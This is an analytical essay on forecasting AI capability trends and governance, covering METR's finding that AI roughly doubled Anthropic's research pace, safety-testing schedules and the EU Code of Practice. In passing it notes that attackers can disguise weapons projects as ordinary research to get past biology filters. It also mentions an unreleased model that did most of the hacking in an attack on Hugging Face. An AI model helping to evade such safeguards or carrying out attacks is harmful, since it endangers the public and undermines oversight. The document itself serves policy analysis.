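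More precise filters can reduce this problem but not remove it, because dangerous and useful biology overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can use the same overlap to disguise a weapons project as ordinary research. Anthropic now lets biomedical organizations apply for access to the less restricted Mythos models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This helps established laboratories more than students or small companies.

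A single threshold also forces an all-or-nothing choice. gentic.news describes a proposal for intermediate warning levels at which safeguards would keep tightening unless the developer showed that its model was safe. A mistake about exactly where the threshold lies would then matter less. Safeguards at any level still have to be switched on, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

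Setting the line early is a good answer to the problem of unknown thresholds, but it gives up part of the argument from trends. A skeptic who accepts it no longer holds that rules can wait for evidence of danger, and is close to the position Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023. Skeptics and defenders would then disagree mainly about how burdensome the duties should be and how early they should start. A measured trend helps decide when they should start, because it can be used to estimate roughly when models will reach the line.

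### Finding the line with trials

A skeptic can also propose finding the threshold by experiment. If trials measured how much each generation of models helps people, regulators could see the effect grow and act before it became serious. Measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, is especially useful here because it can reveal an effect even when almost nobody completes the whole task.

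Such trials are expensive compared with benchmarks. The 153 participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. That is nine times as long as Kwa and colleagues needed to time people on METR's original tasks. If participants earned $25 an hour, their time would cost about $570,000, not counting staff, materials and the laboratory.

A trial that could reliably detect a doubling of the odds would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. That estimate applies the method they used to plan their sample to the success rate they observed. At the same attendance and pay, paying the participants would cost about $3.2 million. A government or a leading AI company could afford that, so money is not the main obstacle.

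Time is a bigger problem, because almost eight months passed between the first session in June 2025 and publication in February 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best time horizon grows more than fourfold in that period, so the models in the trial were well behind at publication. By November 2026 the best horizon was about 20 times that of o3. Nobody knows how much this progress improves a model's ability to help a beginner in a laboratory.

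Anthropic's exercises last days rather than weeks, but they are much smaller. In its trial of chemical risks for Mythos 5, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. The company may skip such trials for models that do not advance its frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping them leaves longer gaps between measurements.

Trials would stay useful for longer if they showed how the benefit grows with a model's general ability. Regulators could try fitting curves to trial results, as Ruan and colleagues did for prompting techniques. They would need several comparable trials on successive models, with an effect large enough to measure, because one trial with an effect close to zero cannot show how steep the curve is.

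## AI speeding up AI research: a trend that can change its own slope

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever produced past progress will continue at the same rate. AI progress has mostly come from people who devised experiments and ran them on a growing supply of computing power. If AI systems take over much of this work, each better model speeds up work on the next one, and the trend can steepen without a larger budget. METR checked whether this had begun at Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026.

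### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it mostly used to analyze the data. Anthropic could decline METR's requests.

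METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI, the scale on which Claude Mythos Preview had scored above trend. It included models that Anthropic had not released, each dated from the day most employees could use it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try these models itself.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
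| Main fit to Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's choice of method matters at least as much, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested two reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

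The overall judgment also draws on evidence other than benchmarks, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

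Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The public can see that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but has to trust METR for most of the explanation.

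### Twice as fast as what?

News reports and commentators describe the comparison differently. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. Cotra compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it. METR's baseline was longer, from March 2024 to October 2025. Every version gives the same ratio if Anthropic's progress was steady over those 19 months, but if it was already speeding up, a comparison with the final year alone would give a ratio below two.

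The baseline also matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 uses it to define a threshold of dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than extra computing power or some other input, is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, though not yet a twofold one. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was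 low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before the review came out, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already met it.

Anthropic had set a numerical threshold for AI speeding up AI research, whereas in biology it had never said what score would count as dangerous. It still could not tell whether it had passed the threshold, because the uncertainty in its measurement was larger than the gap between the measurement and the threshold.

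Few people had predicted that the rate of progress would double. In June, after Mythos 5, Anthropic had concluded that its progress was back on its earlier slope. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that a system card published about six weeks before the assessment already put the factor at 1.5 or more. The new slope is about 29 points a year on Anthropic's scale, compared with about 15 before. Extending the old line from October 2025 would have given a prediction about 14 points too low a year later, equivalent to 11 months of progress at the old rate.

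### One jump and a smaller bend

The public models alone fit a different account, in which Anthropic's progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz considers this a fair reading of the public models but not of the full set, because the unreleased models are too far above the trend line it implies.

Task lengths may have both jumped and begun growing faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, left out the mid-sized Sonnet models, and found that a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits the later points quite well. The line is 1.69 times as steep if the new model is assumed to take ten weeks to affect research. dprkay suspects that the pace has recently doubled, as METR judged, but that it was only about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026.

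These two readings lead to similar forecasts. A slope 1.65 times the old one is about 25 points a year, compared with METR's 29. After a year, the difference is about 4 points, or two months of progress. A forecast from the old slope would be far too low under either reading.

They differ more in the causes they suggest. A jump at Mythos Preview could come from a larger model, which would leave less of the year's progress for AI assistance to explain. dprkay also lists hiring as a possible cause. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

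A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after the assessment came out, makes a stronger objection. Epoch AI had linked the industry's 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, but nostalgebraist points out that the speed-up was at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. So each company doubled its pace once, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may have got large-scale reinforcement learning working a year later than OpenAI did.

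Two of the industry's public trends support this. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose at about the same rate in the first half of 2026 as in 2025, and METR's time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November. If AI assistance had sped up the whole field, both trends should have started to steepen, unless the companies had not released their best models. METR did see unreleased models at Anthropic, along with evidence about the cause that nobody else can examine, so nostalgebraist's explanation is possible but not the more likely one. Anthropic's new slope should hold steady if nostalgebraist is right, and keep rising as the models improve if METR is right.

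### From a doubled pace to ten times the labor

A company must do much more than twice as much research to improve its models twice as fast. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

1. A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. AI assistance improves the methods but does not supply more chips. The methods must therefore improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
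2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so research output is proportional to √(labor × experiment computation). With the same computing power, two to three times the output requires the square of that in labor, or 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The human staff still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labor just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary increase at roughly tenfold.

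The first step follows from simple algebra. If better methods account for a share s of past progress, measured as growth in the logarithm of effective compute, and the overall pace rises by a factor a, the methods must improve faster by a factor of

(a − (1 − s)) / s.

For a = 2, this gives 3 if methods and computing power contributed equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed two-thirds. The next table applies the first two steps to METR's range, assuming equal shares and attributing the whole speed-up to AI.

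| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, the third row falls from 9 to just under 7. The result also depends on the weight given to labor. If labor counts for two-thirds of research output and experiments for one-third, tripling the output takes about 5 times the labor; if the weights are reversed, it takes 27 times. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and it varies by a factor of ten across METR's range alone. The calculation also assumes that equal steps on Anthropic's index reflect equal growth in the logarithm of effective compute.

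Cotra uses "tenfold labor" to mean that researchers think, read and write ten times as fast, as if they had ten days in every ordinary day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines the productivity gain as how much faster employees would have to work at everything, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a factor of four with Mythos.

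Other evidence gives lower figures, mostly from earlier in the year:

- In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. It calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity.
- Kwa (2026) worked out what that much code implies under standard economic models, assuming that its quality had not fallen. All of them put the increase in a researcher's output from coding agents above a factor of 2. Others at METR disagree with him.
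- In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. They estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

The one figure near ten comes from informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, where staff answered with emoji. In October they estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had given their answers little thought. The estimate is close to Cotra's calculation, but both numbers are uncertain enough that the agreement could be a coincidence.

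### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

If today's models already multiply research labor, better ones should multiply it further. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. However, a doubled pace does not by itself show that progress will compound. Davidson takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research fully, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realized. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of computing power.

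Whether it keeps accelerating depends on the strength of a loop. Suppose that each extra point of capability leads, through better research, to r further points. If r is one half, an extra point brings half a point, then a quarter, and so on. The total is 2 points, and the acceleration dies out. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the one before. Davidson breaks the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings say about each:

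- **From capability to labor.** A moderate rise in Anthropic's scores came with a large rise in useful research labor, so this stage is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From labor to research effort.** Some economists argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out most of the benefit of extra labor. Anthropic's pace doubled although its computing power did not grow faster than before, which counts against the strong form of that view. The shortage could still start to matter later.
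- **From effort to capability.** Davidson thinks this stage is slightly stronger than he had believed, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier.

METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the details. Some limits may be hard to see from a year of data. A few training methods might work only in very large models, and nobody could discover those methods without first building such models. AI labor also costs money. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the tenth of the company's researchers who use the most tokens were each spending $7,500 a day on them in August, after that spending had doubled in about five weeks. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, it is roughly $190,000 per researcher per working year, and three more doublings would take it to $1.5 million.

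METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life." So the doubling in Anthropic's pace came mostly from AI helping people, and it is weak evidence of what would happen once people are no longer needed. Davidson thinks full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop dies out, and that this speedup alone would be more than society can handle.

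### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Anthropic's index measures finished models. In November, OpenAI published a measure of pretraining alone, which shows a much sharper bend. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 pretrained models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better prediction means a lower loss.

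In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to these results for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Capability gains sped up, although standard, well-tested scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. These laws describe loss as a fixed minimum plus a part that shrinks by a constant percentage each time training computation grows by a given factor. If that part starts at 1.00 and each year's growth in computation cuts it by 10%, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last.

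But the old rate may have been unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes this to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then solving the problem and applying a backlog of research and computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the company's model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the slow years and the fast months belong to one trend. Since GPT-3.5, loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

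The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI concedes that its sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, which affects the loss unless it is corrected for.

Loss does not reflect post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. A forecaster who watched only loss in 2024 would have missed reasoning models.

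In 2026 the two kinds of measure diverged in the opposite direction, with OpenAI's loss breaking its trend while the ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR proposed on 5 December to explain this. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so an improvement in pretraining need not produce a proportional gain once a model can reason at length. If the hypothesis holds, skeptics can say that the index stayed predictable despite a large change in pretraining. A defender can answer that no one knew beforehand how much of that change would carry over to the finished models.

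None of this shows how much AI contributed to OpenAI's pretraining. gw's explanation needs only human researchers and idle chips.

### Google's steady rate, and AI at work inside the companies

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

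The company's message has since shifted. In late November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant a more recent effect, or the October figures may have been too coarse to show it. Google's case does show that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the pace of research, since the slope of the capability index did not change while AI was writing most of the code.

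Naam argues from everyday work at OpenAI and Google that the forecasts are wrong. He converts the ECI scores of each company's models into time horizons at 80% reliability. These are 33 times as long as the horizons on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. This slower growth, though measured over only four months, damages the argument from trends more than the gap does, because a constant gap would shift a forecast's dates without changing its slope.

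Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. The first is that the ECI may not be the right starting point. His horizons come from a conversion, and METR did not measure them.

The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam's comparison uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His results and METR's could therefore both be correct.

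The third is that some real tasks are impossible, for example because the person asking left out something essential. If 10% of tasks are impossible at every length, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and under Ord's constant-failure model its 80% horizon is cut almost in half. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls by almost three-quarters, and at 20% it falls to zero however capable the agent is.

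Differences in how people time the tasks could explain even more of the gap. METR's times come from newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own staff in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI and Google base their figures on their own employees' times, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Impossible tasks might account for much of the rest.

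AI can speed up research even if its horizon on real work is short. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. An assistant that reliably completes only short tasks can have this effect as long as a person chooses the tasks and checks the results, but it could not run the research alone. Outsiders would need the same measurement from each company over a longer period to tell whether the 80% horizon on real work is growing fast enough to change that. Anthropic, where METR found the doubling, has not published such measurements.

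## Testing schedules and legal duties that assume steady progress

A rule that requires a new safety test every few months assumes that a model will not improve so much between tests that the earlier result becomes misleading. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote such schedules into their safety policies, and the European Union has since added duties to forecast dangerous abilities and to leave a margin for error. These rules are a practical test of the argument from trends, because the people who wrote them had to decide how much to rely on it.

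### The companies' first schedules

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 promised an evaluation after every fourfold jump in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 15 October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed. Either of two conditions was enough:

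- The model had improved on automated tests in risky fields by "4x or more in Effective Compute."
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

A model's effective compute here grows by a factor of K if its performance improves as much as it would have with K times the pretraining compute, which is the same idea as the compute-equivalent gain. Anthropic planned to track this quantity during pretraining, but it counted later improvements "in calendar time" because it had no precise metric for their effect. The compute condition therefore brings tests forward when pretraining speeds up, while the calendar condition treats any six months of post-training as the same amount of progress.

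Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, used similar units. The company aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress." It wanted a model to fail its early warning tests only if the model was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a dangerous level. If a model passed those tests before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause the model's deployment or development, or add other protections such as more precise tests.

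Both companies allowed for foreseeable improvements after a test, such as better scaffolding. Anthropic's assessors had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements." So the policy relied on the argument from trends for ordinary progress but explicitly excluded the surprising advances that worry defenders of the surprise argument. Anthropic added that the effect of future enhancements was very difficult to estimate given the state of research.

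### Why the schedules changed

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. An Anthropic employee wrote in a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that there had been significant under-elicitation, although the models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk to be low.

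In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic called the new schedule weaker than the original. Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and the critic wanted a firm commitment to assess at least every six months. Both sides had a point, because a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find, but even a careful test goes out of date if the next one is too far away.

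Anthropic also gave up on a fixed margin. Its 2023 policy had called for a sixfold buffer between the capability level its tests could detect and the dangerous level, but its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish that buffer. The company admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It replaced the number with a duty to forecast informally how further training and elicitation would change the results before the next round of testing. Using the argument from trends, it considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

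The change came a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, just as METR's time horizon was entering its period of fastest growth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 31 March that year, still had the same two conditions.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the version of 8 July 2026, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also produce an analysis outside that cycle when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed. It must publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models.

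This rule better suits a company that announced six notable models between February and July 2026, since testing only at fixed intervals could have missed several of them. But "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, unlike the old fourfold rule, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether Anthropic has complied. The 30 days also start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which could be some time after employees begin using the model.

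Google DeepMind made a similar change. By February 2025, it allowed itself to test more often, or change the score that triggers an alert, if progress became too fast for its safety buffer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, ties full assessments to events. The company conducts one before first releasing a new frontier model outside Google, except for low-risk releases such as those to a small group of trusted testers. It checks later versions after post-training and repeats the full assessment if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that the model is safe.

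Anthropic and Google DeepMind both started with testing rules based on a fixed amount of progress or time, and their rules now depend much more on examining each new model. Neither company decided that progress was unpredictable. Anthropic said that specific testing methods become outdated as research advances, and Google DeepMind's current list of changes doesn't explain why it dropped the intervals.

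### How much margin six months requires

Suppose that danger begins at a time horizon of H, and that testers must act before any model reaches it. If they test every n months and the horizon doubles every d months, they have to raise the alarm at

H / 2^(n/d).

The margin is the factor by which the task horizon grows between tests. Over a six-month interval, it is about 1.8 if the horizon doubles every 7 months and 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Dividing a hazard threshold of 100 hours by this margin means testers would have to act at 55 hours in the first case and 31 hours in the second.

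Testing also takes time, and Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month to finish an assessment and decide what to do. A new model may also be above the trend. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, which made its hacking horizon very roughly four times as long as the trend implied. The table adds these allowances one at a time.

| What the margin has to cover | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
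|---|---|---|
| Three months of growth | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Six months of growth | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Six months of growth and one month of testing | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| The same, plus a fourfold jump | 8 times | 15 times |

At the faster rate, three months now bring as much growth as six months did under METR's original trend. To keep the same amount of growth between tests, a company would have to return to the three-month interval that Anthropic found too short for good testing.

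A margin based on too long a doubling time runs out early. If testers assume a doubling every 7 months but the true doubling time is 3.6 months, their 1.8-fold margin lasts about three months, and a model could be above the hazard threshold for almost three more before the next test. METR's task-length estimates more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That increase would have exceeded the 1.8-fold margin, although the second estimate may be too high. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was at least three times the November level, so the larger margin would barely have been enough, if at all.

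Weak elicitation can use up the margin before any time passes. A tester who had kept to AISI's old token limit for hacking tasks would have underestimated the longest horizon by a factor of seven, more than twice the allowance for six months of fast growth. Testers can reduce this error, unlike a future jump, by spending more on each test.

Some abilities also improve too quickly for a six-month testing schedule to track. On Anthropic's Firefox test, about three months of ordinary progress takes models from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding. Models could therefore fail nearly every attempt in one scheduled round of testing and succeed at nearly every attempt in the next, even if progress stayed on trend.

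The fourfold compute rule would not necessarily have closed these gaps. The first reasoning models gained about a year of progress on the ECI from a stage of training that can add very little computation. If developers measure effective compute only during pretraining, such a method does not count towards the fourfold rule, and the calendar rule might not require an assessment for up to six months. Anthropic let its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, order an assessment at any time, which would have helped if the officer had recognized the method's importance.

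The drawback of using the full margin in the bottom row is that testers would raise the alarm long before danger began. With a threshold of 100 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would raise it at 6.5 hours, about 14 months early. Allowing for uncertainty about the threshold itself, which can be as large as a factor of 10 in biology, would make the alarm earlier still.

### Forecasting duties in the EU's Code of Practice

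The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was among the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter, cited as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

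Each developer that signs must divide the main risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The developer must then estimate when one of its models will first enter a higher tier than any of its current models has reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with other companies.

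This duty assumes that progress can be forecast, but it requires less of a forecast than the strongest argument from trends does. A company may give a range of dates, and the forecast covers its own models, which it knows better than any outsider does. Its staff can see early results from training runs and know when they plan to train a larger model. The Code does not require signatories to show that their earlier estimates were accurate, although a regulator that kept the estimates could check. If a company describes its next tier as vaguely as Anthropic describes significant help with a biological weapon, even a precise date will be hard to test.

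Forecasts also affect what signatories may do. They commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. A company could therefore have to respond to a steep capability trend while its model's risks are still acceptable.

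Samwald and colleagues set no number for the Code's safety margin. They require it to be appropriate to the risk and to allow for several kinds of error. Their examples include improvements made after the test, weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments," which fairly closely match the errors in the earlier cases. A developer whose past assessments had been too low by a factor of three would have a reason to widen its margin, but two companies could still choose very different margins under the same text. Anthropic had concluded a year earlier that the science could not support a precise figure, so a fixed number in the Code might have been arbitrary.

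The duties on elicitation are more concrete. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must use state-of-the-art methods and at least match the efforts of people likely to misuse the model. They can adjust computing budgets, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tune the model. They must also test the model the way they expect customers to use it, for example with similar tools. A hacking test that used one plain scaffold and a small token limit would probably fail this standard.

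Signatories send a report on each new model to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or they will release a more capable model within a month. Further post-training, new tools or a larger computing budget can each require an earlier update. A developer that is deliberately changing a model already on the market must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

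The duties that best address the surprise argument require disclosure and do not depend on a trend line. Signatories must describe the techniques they intend to use over the next six months and how future models may differ. They must also report developments that change the overall risk, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. Under these rules, a company preparing a method like OpenAI's reasoning training might have had to tell regulators about it, though it might not have known how large the effect would be.

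Someone has to read and understand these reports, but the chairs and vice-chairs warned in a statement published with the Code that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to watch the frontier of AI development. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit. They also doubted that the AI Act's computing threshold would keep working. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The chairs had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

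### The American response to individual models

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

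Testing a finished model before release avoids most of the forecasting problem, because testers can examine the model itself and the best horizon grows by only about 21% in 30 days at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Thirty days is just enough for ordinary evaluations, since the EU's Code suggests at least 20 working days for most of them, but it is too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one with 153 novices.

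The withdrawal supports Dean Ball's view that frightened governments move fast. It required no new law, and the models were unavailable for less than three weeks. But the Commerce Department could act quickly because it already had export-control powers, which Congress had not designed for assessing AI models. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore cannot easily tell what would cause the next withdrawal.

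The industry's trend line on the ECI could have helped the government prepare. Anthropic's record-setting model that June scored within about a point of the line, so officials could have known months ahead roughly how capable the summer's models would be. They could have used that time to settle on tests and publish criteria, though they could not have predicted from the trend whether a particular model would be dangerous.

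### Timed tests, standing safeguards and licenses

Scheduling tests is the use of trends that suits skeptics best, because each test corrects the starting point and errors build up over only one interval. ryan_greenblatt's forecast of a doubling every 170 days put agents' arrival at a 40-hour horizon about eight months too late. Over six months, the same error would leave a forecast only about two months behind the current trend. Defenders can accept scheduled tests and still object that a new method can make last week's result obsolete. That is a good reason to add tests when a developer changes its methods, gives a model new tools or starts using a stronger model internally, but a weak reason to drop the schedule, since scheduled tests catch gradual changes that nobody thought important enough to report.

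Standing safeguards, such as filters and protection against theft that apply to every model above a certain level, depend less on forecasts. The margins above strengthen the case for them, because once an allowance for jumps sets the alarm more than a year ahead of the danger, there is little benefit in waiting for a test before turning safeguards on. Testing every month instead of every six would reduce the 15-fold margin only to about sixfold, since most of what remains is the allowance for a jump. Skeptics can fairly reply that a fourfold jump in one dangerous ability is a single case, and that broad filters block useful research. The argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that impose little burden and for irreversible harms.

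Licensing requires permission before release, whereas the EU's Code only requires developers to send in their report by the time a model goes on sale. Skeptics of licensing can cite the June withdrawal as proof that a government can remove a model it never licensed, provided the model runs on its developer's computers. But nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if a test six months later reveals a dangerous ability. The surprise argument therefore supports prior approval more strongly for open models than for hosted ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that other open models soon catch up anyway, which limits what a license can achieve regardless of how accurate forecasts are.

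A license to release would also not have covered the model that did most of the hacking in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Anthropic's 30-day rule for models in internal use is closer to what that case required, but the company decides when the 30 days begin.
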